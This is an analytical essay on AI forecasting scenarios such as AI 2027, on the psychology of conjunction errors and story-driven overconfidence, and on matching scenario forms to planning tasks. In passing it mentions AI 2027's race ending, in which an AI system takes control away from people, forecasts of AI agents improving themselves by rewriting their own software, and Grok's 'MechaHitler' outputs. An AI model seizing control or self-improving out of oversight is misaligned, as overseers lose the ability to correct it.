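There are very few scenarios to learn from. The two with the most thorough gradings have the same lead author, and people went back to the 2021 story largely because it had done well. He began that story at a workshop, and the gradings don't cover the other stories from it. *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, also predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge,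 and one as wrong, which was that openly available models would fade away.

Vague claims are another difficulty. One of the 35 claims from the 2021 story was that in 2022 "the hype is building", which would be hard to get wrong. *AI 2027* predicted that chatbots in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. But in July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote limits the prediction to behaviour that users hadn't encouraged, and users had partly encouraged Grok's, so the team couldn't decide how to score the prediction. Lifland told Filan that the writers faced a trade-off, since vague statements are more likely to come true but specific ones are more useful to think about.

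A high hit rate may therefore show only that the forecaster made safe predictions. According to State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026), 31 of the 59 predictions that the yearly industry report made from 2018 to 2024 came true (53%). That is almost the same as the 54% for the 2021 story, but the similarity means little because nobody has shown that the two sets of predictions were equally hard. *Predictions* notes that the report could have scored well by predicting that nothing unusual would happen.

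The 35 claims aren't 35 separate tests either. If language models improve quickly, then chatbots, investment and revenue all tend to grow together. In the simple case where every pair of claims has the same correlation ρ, n claims tell us as much about a forecaster's accuracy as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With an invented correlation of 0.3, the 35 claims are worth 35/11.2, or about three.

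Nobody compared these scenarios with simple trend lines, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. *AI 2027* mostly extended existing trends for 2025 and 2026, so a match in those years supports the trends but is little evidence for the rest of the story. The nearest thing to a comparison is a survey of forecasters, who made some of the same mistakes without writing a story. They predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, when the actual score was 81%, and their forecast for the leading companies' combined revenue was about half the actual figure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* adds that people can agree about test scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will come, because some think the tests matter less than others do. Scores from 2025 therefore can't settle that disagreement.

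Trend lines can also fail badly. According to Alexander's review, quoted in comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the Cotra forecast that Kokotajlo used in 2021 was close on spending and the price of computing, but it had algorithms improving by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. A proper comparison of trends and stories would give one group the trends and ask another to write stories from them, put the same dated questions to both, and have outsiders grade the answers without knowing which group wrote them.

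### Scenarios for preparation

None of this scoring suits a scenario written to prepare for a possibility. The health ministry's four stories describe different versions of 2032, so at least three would fail as forecasts however well the team had worked. It would make more sense to ask whether any of the stories included the trouble that came, and whether the ministry handled it better for having thought about it beforehand. Both questions apply to the whole set, and the second also requires a guess about what the ministry would have done without the stories.

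A useful warning can also turn out false because people act on it. If a laboratory reads a story about the theft of an AI model and improves its security enough to prevent one, the story was wrong but useful. *AI 2027* is a forecast, but it has a similar problem, since its writers would be delighted if its race ending never happened. In August the AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called on all the leading laboratories to slow down together. If they do, and superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong.

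## Do causal stories mislead the people who use them?

A scenario can be useful without coming true, but only if its readers don't become more confident in it than they should be. In the invented theft story, the reasons given for the causal links made the whole story easier to believe without making it more likely. Psychologists have measured this effect, including in some professional forecasters.

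### A reason for the rupture

In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul estimated the chances of various events in 1983. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, who published the results in 1983, asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to completely suspend diplomatic relations. They asked the other group how likely it was that there would be both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations, which the invasion might explain.

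The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.) Probability theory doesn't allow that. Every future with an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension, and relations might break down for some other reason, such as a crisis over Berlin. So the longer description can't be the likelier one:

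P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Two other questions had the same result. The forecasters put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, but the chance of that fall together with a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36%. In a separate study, 245 students gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people. Their estimate was 3.1% for such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

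Tversky and Kahneman think that people tend to answer an easier question, which is how likely the effect would be if the cause had already happened. A break in relations would be fairly likely if Russian troops did enter Poland, and that higher probability raises people's estimate of both events happening.

The result can be read more charitably, because each forecaster saw only one version and so none contradicted themselves. Those who saw only the suspension may never have thought of Poland. If so, the others learned something useful from the story, and the mistake was the first group's low estimate. The smaller gap on the oil question fits this reading, perhaps because a big fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices. Scenarios are meant to remind planners of routes they had overlooked. But a reader who learns from a story that a suspension is possible should then rate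 a suspension by any route at least as likely as the story.

Many people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, even when they see both statements. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey. They asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second can't be more probable, but 58% of the students chose it. When the detail about age was instead about an unrelated Mr G., only 29% of 90 students made the mistake.

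Both versions contain the same extra detail, and it is equally likely to be true in each, so the fall from 58% to 29% comes from breaking the link between age and heart attacks. This is the clearest evidence here that a connection between events misleads people more than added detail does by itself. The link needn't be causal, though, since people may simply know that heart attacks are more common among older people.

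### Canada at 158%

Planners usually write several stories, partly so that nobody will put too much faith in one. Philip Tetlock tried this with political experts, asking them to imagine many ways Canada might break up and the Japanese economy might develop. The economist Bryan Caplan summarises the results in *Mind Wide Open* (Bet On It, first posted on Econlib in 2006). Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

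Psychologists call this unpacking. "Canada breaks up" becomes a series of pictures: Quebec leaves, the Maritime provinces cling to Ontario, Alberta flirts with the United States. Each picture gets a probability of its own, and nobody takes the same amount away from the dull futures. A team that notices the problem might divide everything by 1.58, but that repairs only the total. In this invented case, the expert began with a 30% chance that Canada would break up in some way:

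| | Before | After | After, divided by 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 70% | 65% | 41% |
| Quebec leaves, the rest holds | 20% | 50% | 32% |
| Wider break-up | 10% | 43% | 27% |

The last column adds up to 100%, but the chance of a break-up has nearly doubled, to 59%, even though the expert has learned nothing new about Canada.

Tetlock's experts also raised their estimates for events that then didn't happen. The most affected were specialists in the country concerned who were also "foxes", his name for open-minded people who draw on many ideas. Foxes normally forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, but here the hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd possibilities protected them. That habit has a drawback when experts judge the past. Tetlock and Lebow, in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts with strong theoretical commitments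 were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way.

The exercise covered only two topics. If Quebec had left, some of those raised estimates would have looked like foresight, though the 158% would still have been wrong. The exercise shows that writing more stories doesn't fix the problem. But the experts split up broad possibilities, added vivid detail and supplied causes all at once, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the causes.

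### A murder trial in two orders

Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, ran an experiment with mock jurors that kept the amount of detail fixed. They played 130 students a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 sentences for the prosecution and 50 for the defence. Every student heard all 100 sentences, but the order varied. "Story order" followed the events as they had happened, while "witness order" followed the testimony, in which each witness supplies a few scattered pieces. The students then chose between murder and self-defence.

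| Share choosing "guilty" | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Rearranging the same sentences moved the share of guilty verdicts from 31% to 78%. Telling the prosecution's case as a story raised that share by about 21 percentage points, averaged over the two defence orders, and telling the defence's case as a story lowered it by about 25.

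So arrangement can persuade people without any added detail. But the experiment can't show whether the chronological or the causal order persuaded them, because story order was both. In the trial, a person's reason for an action comes before the action, which comes before its result. Hastie and Pennington's *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* also defines a story in both ways, as events in chronological order that a juror connects by causes and intentions.

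An earlier study by the same two psychologists suggests that readers supply causes when a writer leaves them out. After reaching a verdict, people tended to "recognise" sentences that belonged to the story behind it, including some that they had never read. A reader of the invented timeline who decides that the election brought the security rules is filling a gap in a similar way. A bare chronology may therefore mislead as much as a causal story, and nobody can check a causal link that exists only in the reader's head.

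The jurors were also choosing between two verdicts on a past event, whereas a planner judges a future event that could have any number of outcomes. Hastie and Pennington warn that they studied mainly ordinary criminal trials, and that only further research could show which other decisions people make this way.

None of these experiments gave one group a causal scenario and another group a timeline of the same events. Tests of any kind are rare in this field. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, cite a count of 23 distinct ways of creating scenarios and report that researchers have tested few of them. They attribute this to a long-standing suspicion among management scholars that a laboratory removes the complexity that makes strategy difficult. They accept that the real world is complex but don't think this makes experiments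 worthless.

A direct test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could write the story of the stolen model in four versions of equal length: dates only, causes only, both, and neither, with the events in a jumbled order. Each participant would read one version and estimate the chance of the theft, of the rules, and of both together. If including causes raised the estimate for both together and including dates made no difference, the causal links would be responsible for the increase. The researchers should also ask participants to choose a precaution, since a version that inflates their estimates might still lead to better plans.

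### Too low instead of too high

Someone who knows about all this may multiply the probabilities of the steps to be safe, and end up underestimating how likely the story is. If the right figure for each step of a ten-step story is 90%, the whole story has a 35% chance, but putting each step at 80% gives only 11%. Slightly too much caution at each step makes the story seem less than a third as likely as it is. This error is about as large as the forecasters' gap over Poland, but in the other direction.

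Why would anyone set the steps too low? One reason is that each step that comes true is evidence about what sort of world this is, and people may not update far enough. Suppose AI progress will turn out to be either fast or slow, with even odds. A story has five steps, and each has a 90% chance in the fast world and a 30% chance in the slow one. The first step has a 60% chance. But if it happens, the fast world becomes likelier, and so does the second step. The correct figures keep climbing:

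| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 75% | 84% | 88% | 89% | 30% |
| Too cautious | 60% | 65% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 13% |

The final answer in the second row is less than half of what it should be, even though the forecaster conditions on the earlier steps and gives the last one 70%, which sounds reasonable, even generous. Most people find it hard to picture a world in which four surprising things have already happened, and they judge the fifth by today's standards.

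There is less evidence for this error than for the first. Tversky and Kahneman cite several earlier experiments in which people gave two events together a higher probability than the product of their separate estimates. They take this to mean that people overestimate the combination. But the same mismatch would appear if people had underestimated the separate probabilities, and the comparison alone doesn't show which error they made. A large gap between a planner's gut estimate of a story's probability and the product of the probabilities of its steps is therefore a reason to recheck both numbers, rather than to trust the product because it was calculated.

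Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also covers only one route to an outcome, and a vivid route tends to make people overlook the others. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios favour an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. If the laboratory's move to a secure data centre can go wrong in ten independent ways, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one failure is about 40%, even though each is too unlikely to merit its own story.

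### When no warning comes

One of the main complaints in *Preparing for the future* (Derbyshire and Wright, 2014) is that intuitive logics puts so much weight on how events cause one another that it makes early warnings seem more useful than they are. If a story runs from A to B to C, watching for A seems to give planners time to prepare for C. But C may come about in another way, or A may happen without leading to B or C, like the Diplomacy program in Kokotajlo's 2021 story.

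The absence of a warning sign can do more harm than a false alarm like this one, which is at least visible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a theft is 10%, and that a wave of attempted break-ins comes before 80% of thefts but also occurs 30% of the time when there is no theft. If no wave comes, the laboratory can lower its estimate to about 3%. But if disloyal employees commit half of all thefts, and attempted break-ins are no more common before those thefts than at other times, a wave comes before only 55% of thefts, and its absence still leaves the chance at nearly 7%. A laboratory that had written only the story about foreign hackers would therefore estimate its risk at less than half the true level.

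Adding employees to the story would fix this example, but it wouldn't answer Derbyshire and Wright's broader objection. They treat uncertainty as coming from indeterminism, the idea that present conditions don't determine what happens next. If they are right, listing more causes helps only up to a point, because some surprises have no reliable warning signs.

They propose a step-by-step method, which they call "antifragile", either to replace causal scenarios or to use alongside them. The word comes from the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who uses "fragile" for things that suffer from shocks and "antifragile" for things that gain from them. The planner asks how badly the next shock would damage the organisation, whatever its cause.

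The health ministry would ask what happens to hospitals if the foreign AI model stops working tomorrow. The cause might be export rules, a bankruptcy, a court ruling or a cut cable. Whatever the cause, a hospital is better off if its doctors can make diagnoses without the model for a month. The ministry doesn't need a story about 2032 to test this, because it can switch the model off in one hospital for a weekend.

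### How much can a planner leave out?

This kind of planning still requires some causal knowledge. The ministry can ignore most of what leads up to a shock, but it has to know what the shock would do. For example, it has to know that the model also sorts the queue in the emergency department, so losing it would delay more than diagnoses. Such effects are easier to learn about than the events leading up to a shock, because the ministry can inspect the hospital as it is now.

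Upstream causes matter again once the ministry has a backup. Suppose it keeps the foreign contract and builds its own computing centre as a fallback, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both fail together 1% of the time. But the centre needs imported chips, and rules that stop foreign companies from selling access to their models might also block the chips. If there is a 5% chance of rules that disable both sources, and each still fails 10% of the time overall, the chance of losing both is about 5% rather than 1%. The ministry would discover this only by asking why each source might fail.

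The ministry also can't afford to prepare for every shock. To choose between a backup supplier and a backup generator, it needs some idea of which failure is more likely. Past records may be enough for common failures, but there are no records of governments cutting their allies off from AI, so the ministry has to reason about what would make a government do that.

Recovery is also impossible after some shocks. A laboratory can restore its files from a backup after an attack, but if an AI system has taken control away from people, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*, nobody can carry out a recovery plan. The only useful preparation is prevention, which depends on knowing what causes the loss of control.

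Reducing fragility works best against shocks that an organisation can survive and that could have many different causes. A planner preparing for such shocks can skip the account of how the trouble starts, which is the least reliable part of a scenario.

### Four kinds of cause

Three years later, the same two researchers took nearly the opposite approach and added causes. In practice, according to Derbyshire and Wright (2017), in *Augmenting the intuitive logics scenario planning method for a more comprehensive analysis*, workshops look too much for one kind, which Aristotle called the efficient cause. This is whatever sets a change going. Aristotle distinguished three others, and Derbyshire and Wright build all four into a practical procedure. The table applies them to a house and to the stolen model:

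| Kind of cause | A house | The theft |
|---|---|---|
| Material: what it is made of | Bricks | A trained model is a set of files, which a thief can copy |
| Formal: how it is arranged | The architect's plan | Hundreds of employees can reach the files |
| Efficient: what sets it going | The builder | A spy bribes an engineer |
| Final: what it is for | Shelter | The rival state wants to catch up |

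A whiteboard note that reads "spying" covers only the third row. The causes in the other rows suggest different remedies. The laboratory could cut the number of people with access, or its government could offer the rival something that makes catching up less urgent. Those causes also last longer. Catching the spy removes one efficient cause, but the files are as easy to copy as before and the rival still wants them.

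This is a good answer to the problem Cairns and Wright (2018) describe in *Advanced Methods in Scenario Development*, that workshops leave "cause" undefined and participants draw causal arrows loosely. But it doesn't reduce overconfidence and may increase it. Cairns and Wright themselves say that causal links let planners describe a future "in a persuasive way".

A motive can be particularly persuasive. Tversky and Kahneman gave students a description of a Mr P., an importer with a conviction for smuggling, and asked them to rank possible conclusions of a police investigation by likelihood. One group's list included the statement that he had killed an employee, while the other group's version added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police. In the first group, 23% ranked the killing as more likely than Mr P. being a drug addict, compared with 50% in the second. Yet adding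 the motive can only make the statement less likely, because it excludes killings for any other reason, such as revenge or self-defence.

A team that fills in all four rows will therefore find more places to intervene, but the story will also seem truer to its members. If the team wants to estimate how likely the story is, it should do so before starting on the table, or ask someone who hasn't seen the table to do it.

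### Asking for a surprise

Scenario planners usually answer such complaints by saying that they ask what is plausible, not what is probable. The health ministry's team, for example, gave each cluster of driving forces two outcomes that were "extreme but still plausible". Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting scenario planning to create an expectation for surprises*, tested whether using the word "plausible" makes a difference.

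In a controlled experiment, people worked individually through a simulated version of this stage and assigned values to represent the extreme outcomes for clusters of driving forces. The researchers asked some of them for probable values, others for plausible ones and others for surprising ones. The "plausible" values did not differ significantly from the "probable" ones, while the "surprising" values were more extreme than both. It made no difference whether the clusters were simple or complex. In a follow-up analysis, the researchers found that participants had understood "probable" and "plausible" in much the same way.

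This is awkward for intuitive logics, whose advocates claim that asking what is plausible stretches people's thinking further than asking what is probable. If the ministry's participants heard "plausible" as "fairly likely", they set the corners of the grid too close to the present, and all four stories cover too narrow a range. If they had been asked for a surprise, they might have replaced "free models trail by months" with "free models are ahead", and "sales only to close allies" with "no sales abroad at all".

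A non-significant result doesn't prove that the two words have the same effect, and a group in a workshop might behave differently from people working alone. More importantly, an extreme answer isn't necessarily useful. Participants could satisfy the instruction with a number that nothing could bring about, so a team that asks for surprises still needs somebody to explain how each one might happen. That explanation is again a causal story, but its purpose is to test whether the idea is feasible. Tversky and Kahneman accept this use of scenarios despite their warnings.

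### Stories against stories

The most common remedy is to write several contrasting scenarios. In the murder trial, this worked in one respect, because the two sides' stories largely cancelled each other's advantage. The share of guilty verdicts was 78% when only the prosecution told a story and 31% when only the defense did. When both did, it was 59%, close to the 63% when neither did.

Considering more than one story didn't make people more modest. In Hastie and Pennington's experiment, jurors who heard both sides in story order were more confident in their verdicts than the other jurors. The two psychologists hadn't predicted this. Under their theory, a juror who can see two coherent stories should be less certain of either. Thinking through many scenarios also left Tetlock's experts with probabilities that couldn't all be right.

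Contrasting scenarios therefore help with balance if they are equally well told. If the health ministry's best writer writes "Shut out", the minister may well leave the meeting convinced that the country is about to lose access to AI. An editor could reduce that risk by giving all four stories the same length and the same number of named events and explained steps.

Explicit probabilities attack the problem more directly, and small changes in how people state them have large effects. In another version of the heart-attack question, Tversky and Kahneman asked students for percentages, and compared different ways of asking:

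| How the question was put | Share making the error |
|---|---|
| Percentage with heart attacks, then percentage over 55 with heart attacks | 65% |
| The same, but first estimating the percentage over 55 | 31% |
| Number of men out of 100, instead of percentages | 25% |
| Number out of 100, first estimating the number over 55 | 11% |

Training also helped. Among students who had taken a statistics course, 28% made the error on the original version. The same kind of frequency question could be asked about a scenario: "Out of 100 futures like this one, in how many does a rival steal the model? In how many does the government impose security rules? In how many do both happen?" It is uncertain whether this works as well for unique events, because 100 futures are harder to picture than 100 men in a survey, some of them over 55. The same researchers had much less success with questions about an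 individual's personality, where explanations and bets did little to change people's intuitions.

In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) gave forecasters less than an hour of training against common errors of judgement and tested its effect over a four-year series of geopolitical tournaments. The training improved accuracy by 6–11% compared with untrained forecasters. But the forecasters were answering questions that events would settle, so the result may not apply to people weighing long stories about the future of AI.

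Teams can also separate writing scenarios from estimating how likely they are. *Integrated strategic forecasting*, a proposal from RAND and Metaculus, combines scenario planning with forecasts from a crowd, because scenarios help people imagine unexpected futures but don't show which are likelier. The crowd should probably answer the forecasting questions before reading the stories. A forecaster who first puts the chance of new security rules at 20% can compare that with their estimate after reading ten pages about a theft. If the second estimate is higher, they can ask whether the story revealed a route to new rules that they had missed or only described a familiar one well.

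Prompts for surprise belong at the start of the process, when a team is still choosing what to write about. They widen the range of futures, as intended, but the team may then overestimate the probability of each one they add, the kind of inflation that Tetlock found. When the team assigns probabilities, it should put all the futures in a single list that must add up to 100%, with a line for everything that nobody wrote a story about.

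## Which structure serves which planning task?

People usually want a scenario to help them make a decision. A laboratory has to choose when to order better locks, and a ministry wonders whether a contract would survive a trade war. These decisions require different information, and even a well-written scenario can leave out what the reader needs to decide.

No known experiment has compared the results when planners do the same task with scenarios in different forms. The matches in this table are therefore mostly inferred from what each form contains.

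| Task | What the planner needs to know | Form that supplies it | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling work with a long lead time | When the result will be needed, and how long the work takes | Timeline, with ranges | Reasoning, and one team's experience |
| Choosing where to intervene | What else would change if one event changed | Causal scenario | Reasoning |
| Setting up monitoring | What each event makes likelier, and how soon | Causal scenario with delays | Reasoning |
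| Testing a policy across futures | What conditions the policy would face | Several snapshots | Reasoning, and common practice in governments |
| Explaining a risk to outsiders | How familiar events could lead to the danger | One dated path, with reasons | Reasoning, and indirect evidence from mock juries |

### Work that has to start early

*AI 2040* was meant to have the United States and China agree on a pause before either country had an AI that could outperform the best programmers, but the team then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes how they put a crash programme for this technology earlier in the story, which also changed what they want governments to do now. Astral Codex Ten estimates the technology would take one to two years to develop.

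A causal diagram could have an arrow from inspection technology to the agreement, but it wouldn't show that the work is already urgent. For an agreement in January 2029, development has to start between January 2027 and January 2028.

A single date isn't enough, though, because it may be wrong. Suppose the laboratory in the stolen-model story needs 18 months to improve its security. The timeline has the theft in July 2028, so the work must begin by January 2027. If automation comes a year late, the theft does too, and the laboratory could wait until January 2028. Waiting would save, say, $20 million. But if automation arrives on time, the laboratory spends a year exposed, which raises the chance of a theft from 10% to 50%. If a theft would cost $1 billion, that adds $400 million to the expected loss. Starting early is therefore worthwhile if the chance of automation arriving on time is above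 20/400, or 5%, so the laboratory should plan for the early end of the range even if a later date is much more likely.

Events also differ in whether they move when the schedule slips. The calendar fixes some of them, such as elections and the expiry dates of treaties. Others happen because an earlier event triggers them. This is what a one-year delay does to the story:

| Event | Original date | If automation is a year late | What sets the date |
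|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents do most of the coding | January 2028 | January 2029 | Technical progress |
| A rival state steals the model | July 2028 | July 2029 | Automation |
| The United States holds an election | November 2028 | November 2028 | The calendar |
| The government imposes security rules | January 2029 | January 2030 | The theft |

Delaying every entry by a year puts the American presidential election in November 2029, a year late. Delaying only the automation also causes a problem, because the spies would then steal the model before they had much reason to want it.

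The delay also changes the politics. In the original version, the theft happens during a campaign, and officials work on the rules as one presidential term ends and the next begins. In the delayed version, the president has been in office for almost six months when the theft happens, and may have won without having to say what laboratories should do about spies. The critic's proposed arrow from the election to the timing of the rules matters in the original version, but probably not in the delayed one.

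Some institutions have both scheduled dates and dates that depend on events. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, was due to expire in 2026 after a five-year extension. Its suspension in 2023, over tensions about Ukraine, could have come at another time or not at all. Calendar dates can also be less firm in other countries, since a British prime minister, for example, can call an early election.

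*AI 2040* uses the 2028 American election as a fixed date. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, that AI dominates the campaign in the story and the candidates argue over several possible policies. The winner, whom the scenario doesn't name, carries out the policy they argued for. This avoids a guess like the one *AI 2027* made about Vance, while keeping the date when a new policy could begin.

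### Where would a change do most good?

To choose where to intervene, a planner needs to know what would happen otherwise. Suppose that, once AI agents do most of the coding, there is a 0.5 probability of a theft. Security rules follow with probability 0.8 if there is a theft and 0.2 if there isn't, perhaps because an accident alarms the government. The overall probability of rules is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

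If better security cuts the chance of a theft to 0.1, this becomes

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

Even with perfect security, there would be a 0.2 chance of rules, so a laboratory that wants to avoid them entirely has to find out what else could lead to them.

The laboratory could also work on the second arrow, for example by agreeing on a voluntary standard that makes officials less likely to legislate after a theft. If that lowers the 0.8 to 0.5, the overall probability of rules falls to 0.35. Combining the standard with better security brings it to 0.23. The standard lowers the probability by 15 percentage points by itself, but by only three once the laboratory has better security. A company that judged each project separately would overestimate the effect of doing both.

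These calculations are valid only if the arrows are causal, which the probabilities alone can't show. Suppose instead that rivalry between the two states is high half the time, and that high rivalry always leads to rules and low rivalry never does, whether or not the model is stolen. Thefts happen 80% of the time under high rivalry and 20% of the time under low rivalry. Thefts then happen half the time overall, and rules follow 80% of thefts but only 20% of the cases without one. These figures all match the original example, but preventing thefts with better locks would not make the rules any less likely.

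For forecasting, the person who supplies the 0.8 and the 0.2 can answer the question "If you learned that there had been a theft, how likely would rules be?" For an intervention, that person must instead estimate how likely rules would be if the theft succeeded and if it failed, with everything before it staying the same.

### What to watch, and from when

A company that wants early warning of the rules can watch for either automation or the theft. Automation gives it a year's notice but only a 50% chance that rules will come, while the theft gives six months' notice and an 80% chance. Which signal is more useful depends on how long the company needs to prepare. If a precaution is cheap, the company can start it when it sees automation, despite the lower chance of rules.

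The company also has to decide what to conclude when nothing happens. Suppose a theft, if there is one, is equally likely at any time in the year after automation, and everybody learns about it immediately. After six months without a theft, the chance of one later in the year has fallen from 50% to 33%:

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5) = 0.33

The chance of rules has fallen to 40%. After twelve quiet months it is 20%.

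The year must start when automation happens, not on the date in the scenario. If automation comes in January 2029 but the company began counting in January 2028, it will lower its estimate to 20% just as the danger begins. The events of *AI 2027* first ran behind schedule and some later ran ahead, so a monitoring plan for a scenario like that should also count from milestones.

A lack of news is weaker evidence that no theft occurred if some thefts are kept secret. If only half of all thefts become public within the year, there is still a 33% chance that one occurred after a year without news. A company could reduce this problem by asking for a confidential briefing instead of relying on newspapers.

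A bare timeline supports simpler monitoring, in which somebody ticks off events as they occur. This shows whether the scenario is on schedule, but not what to do when one event happens and the next doesn't. The causal form handles this better, as long as the writer has specified the delay between each cause and its effect.

### One policy, several worlds

A department that wants to know whether its policy would work in very different futures mainly needs a description of the conditions in each one. A snapshot is often enough, and it is quicker to read than a history. The Government Office for Science designed its second set of scenarios for such tests. It left out any action by the British government so that a department can add its own policy to each future and discuss what happens. It also concentrated on outcomes in 2030 because details of particular models could soon be out of date.

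It recommends that departments write more specific versions for their own areas. A health ministry, for instance, would have to work out how a market full of cheap open models would affect a hospital's computer system.

*AI Preparedness*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), uses CFG's five scenarios to help assess more than 40 policy options for Europe. Evaluators judged how urgent, politically feasible and difficult each option was, and how it would perform in each scenario. They also stated their confidence in each option and picked their ten favourites. CFG kept 20 options. It argues, for example, that a unified European capital market would be critical if a few companies dominated AI or if the United States and China were in an arms race, but less urgent if progress stalled.

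The 20 selected options are supposed to do well in every scenario. However, the evaluators' confidence and votes also influenced the selection, so some options could have been chosen partly because they were popular. CFG flagged an option as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators thought it carried serious risks in a particular scenario. CFG listed the capital market plan among the six most urgent options, even though it scored low on political feasibility and high on difficulty.

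Looking for options that work in every future will probably also exclude a measure that would be vital in one future and useless in the others. CFG acknowledges that it gave such options lower priority. If that one future is dangerous enough, the government needs the measure anyway, as a separate hedge.

Snapshots can also leave out the move from one world to another. The ten-year contract in the earlier example scored well in "One shop", where two companies sell to everybody, and badly in "Shut out", where only close allies can buy. A ministry might sign it in the first world and be in the second three years later. CFG also had to consider dates, because a secure data centre takes years to build and a government in a rapid take-off would need to have one already.

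### Routes to disaster and to safety

Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* proposes a way to organise tests when the concern is an existential catastrophe. It counts extinction, permanent loss of human control and permanent dystopia as catastrophes of this kind. The approach has three parts:

- Strategic parameters are features of the world that determine which policies make sense, such as the time left before transformative AI and how hard it is to make AI safe.
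- Threat models describe catastrophes and the steps immediately before them.
- Theories of victory describe ways of avoiding catastrophe and the steps that lead there.

The planner combines parameter values into scenarios, then asks whether a strategy would block a threat model or help bring about a theory of victory. So the approach joins a snapshot of conditions to a short causal story. It includes dates only if time is one of the parameters.

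Whether a parameter is fixed or open to choice depends on the actor. The health ministry has to take American export rules as given, while officials in Washington can change them. A planner should therefore name the actor before deciding which parameters count as policy options.

Parameters can also interact. In one example, the time until AGI and the difficulty of making it safe each have three values, which gives nine scenarios. People might prefer 20 years to five because they would have more time to prepare, but if AI turns out to be easy to make safe, they might prefer to have its benefits sooner. Convergence Analysis contrasts this example with a study of European competition law by Hua and Belfield, whose parameters allowed 486 combinations. They mostly assessed the law against one parameter at a time, which made the work manageable but missed many interactions like this one.

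Convergence Analysis thinks theories of victory may be more useful than threat models, since it's easier to design a strategy for reaching one outcome than for avoiding many. It also wants a victory to last. A constant 1% risk of catastrophe each year adds up to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, over a century. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and falls by a twentieth every year, the total never exceeds about 18%. A treaty that only stops the yearly risk from growing may therefore work better as a way to gain time than as a final goal.

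Since most strategies will work only in some scenarios, Convergence Analysis also recommends using scenarios to find the questions that forecasters should answer.

### A workshop that tried both

An early attempt to do this was a two-day workshop held in 2023 by the forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just called for a six-month pause in AI development. Aldred (2023) describes the procedure in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop*. The organisers wrote four scenarios of 2030 that differed in how fast AI took off and how far companies and countries cooperated. Experts listed developments that would make each one more likely, ranked them, and matched about 20 of them with actions that the US government or AI labs could take. Mixed teams of experts and professional forecasters then estimated probabilities.

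Many of the questions were conditional. Forecasters estimated how likely a policy would be if a warning event happened, or how likely a dangerous development would be if a policy were in force. The median forecast was a 90% chance that AI agents would start improving themselves by rewriting the software around them, falling to 67% if the government restricted how models could call on themselves. The forecasters gave such restrictions only a 7% chance by 2027. On these figures, a campaign that raised that chance to 17% would reduce the chance of self-improvement by 2.3 percentage points (0.1 × 23). A planner can compare that with other uses of the same money, which the four scenarios alone wouldn't allow.

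Public events since then settle a few of the forecasts. This is a rough check, not an official scoring:

| Forecast | Probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The US requires companies to report large training runs, by 2026 | 15% | An executive order did so in October 2023; a new president revoked it in January 2025 |
| Open-source developers produce an equivalent of GPT-4, by 2027 | 45% | Yes, if models that companies publish for download count |
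| Both main candidates discuss AI meaningfully in the 2024 US presidential debate | 40% | No |
| The US limits computing power for training, by 2025 | 10%, or 30% after a moderate AI catastrophe | No |

The forecasters were too pessimistic about reporting rules, which arrived within six months. A handful of results is too few to judge their overall accuracy, and only five or six people answered a typical question. Aldred warns that the figures have "low to moderate resilience", meaning they could easily change. Convergence Analysis also cites an analysis of an earlier tournament in which Metaculus forecasts of AI progress only narrowly beat chance, though other analysts judged its record on AI more favorably.

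The most useful forecasts for policy are also the hardest to score. Nobody can check both the 67% and the 90%, because the first applies only if the government restricts how models call on themselves and the second only if it doesn't. The restriction also may not explain the whole 23-point difference in the rivalry example, because a government that passes it probably already worries about AI and may be taking other precautions.

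Definitions can also mislead. The workshop put the chance of a "moderate AI catastrophe" by 2030 at 80%, but it counted any disaster that led even one senior official, such as a foreign minister in one of five major powers, to express concern in public.

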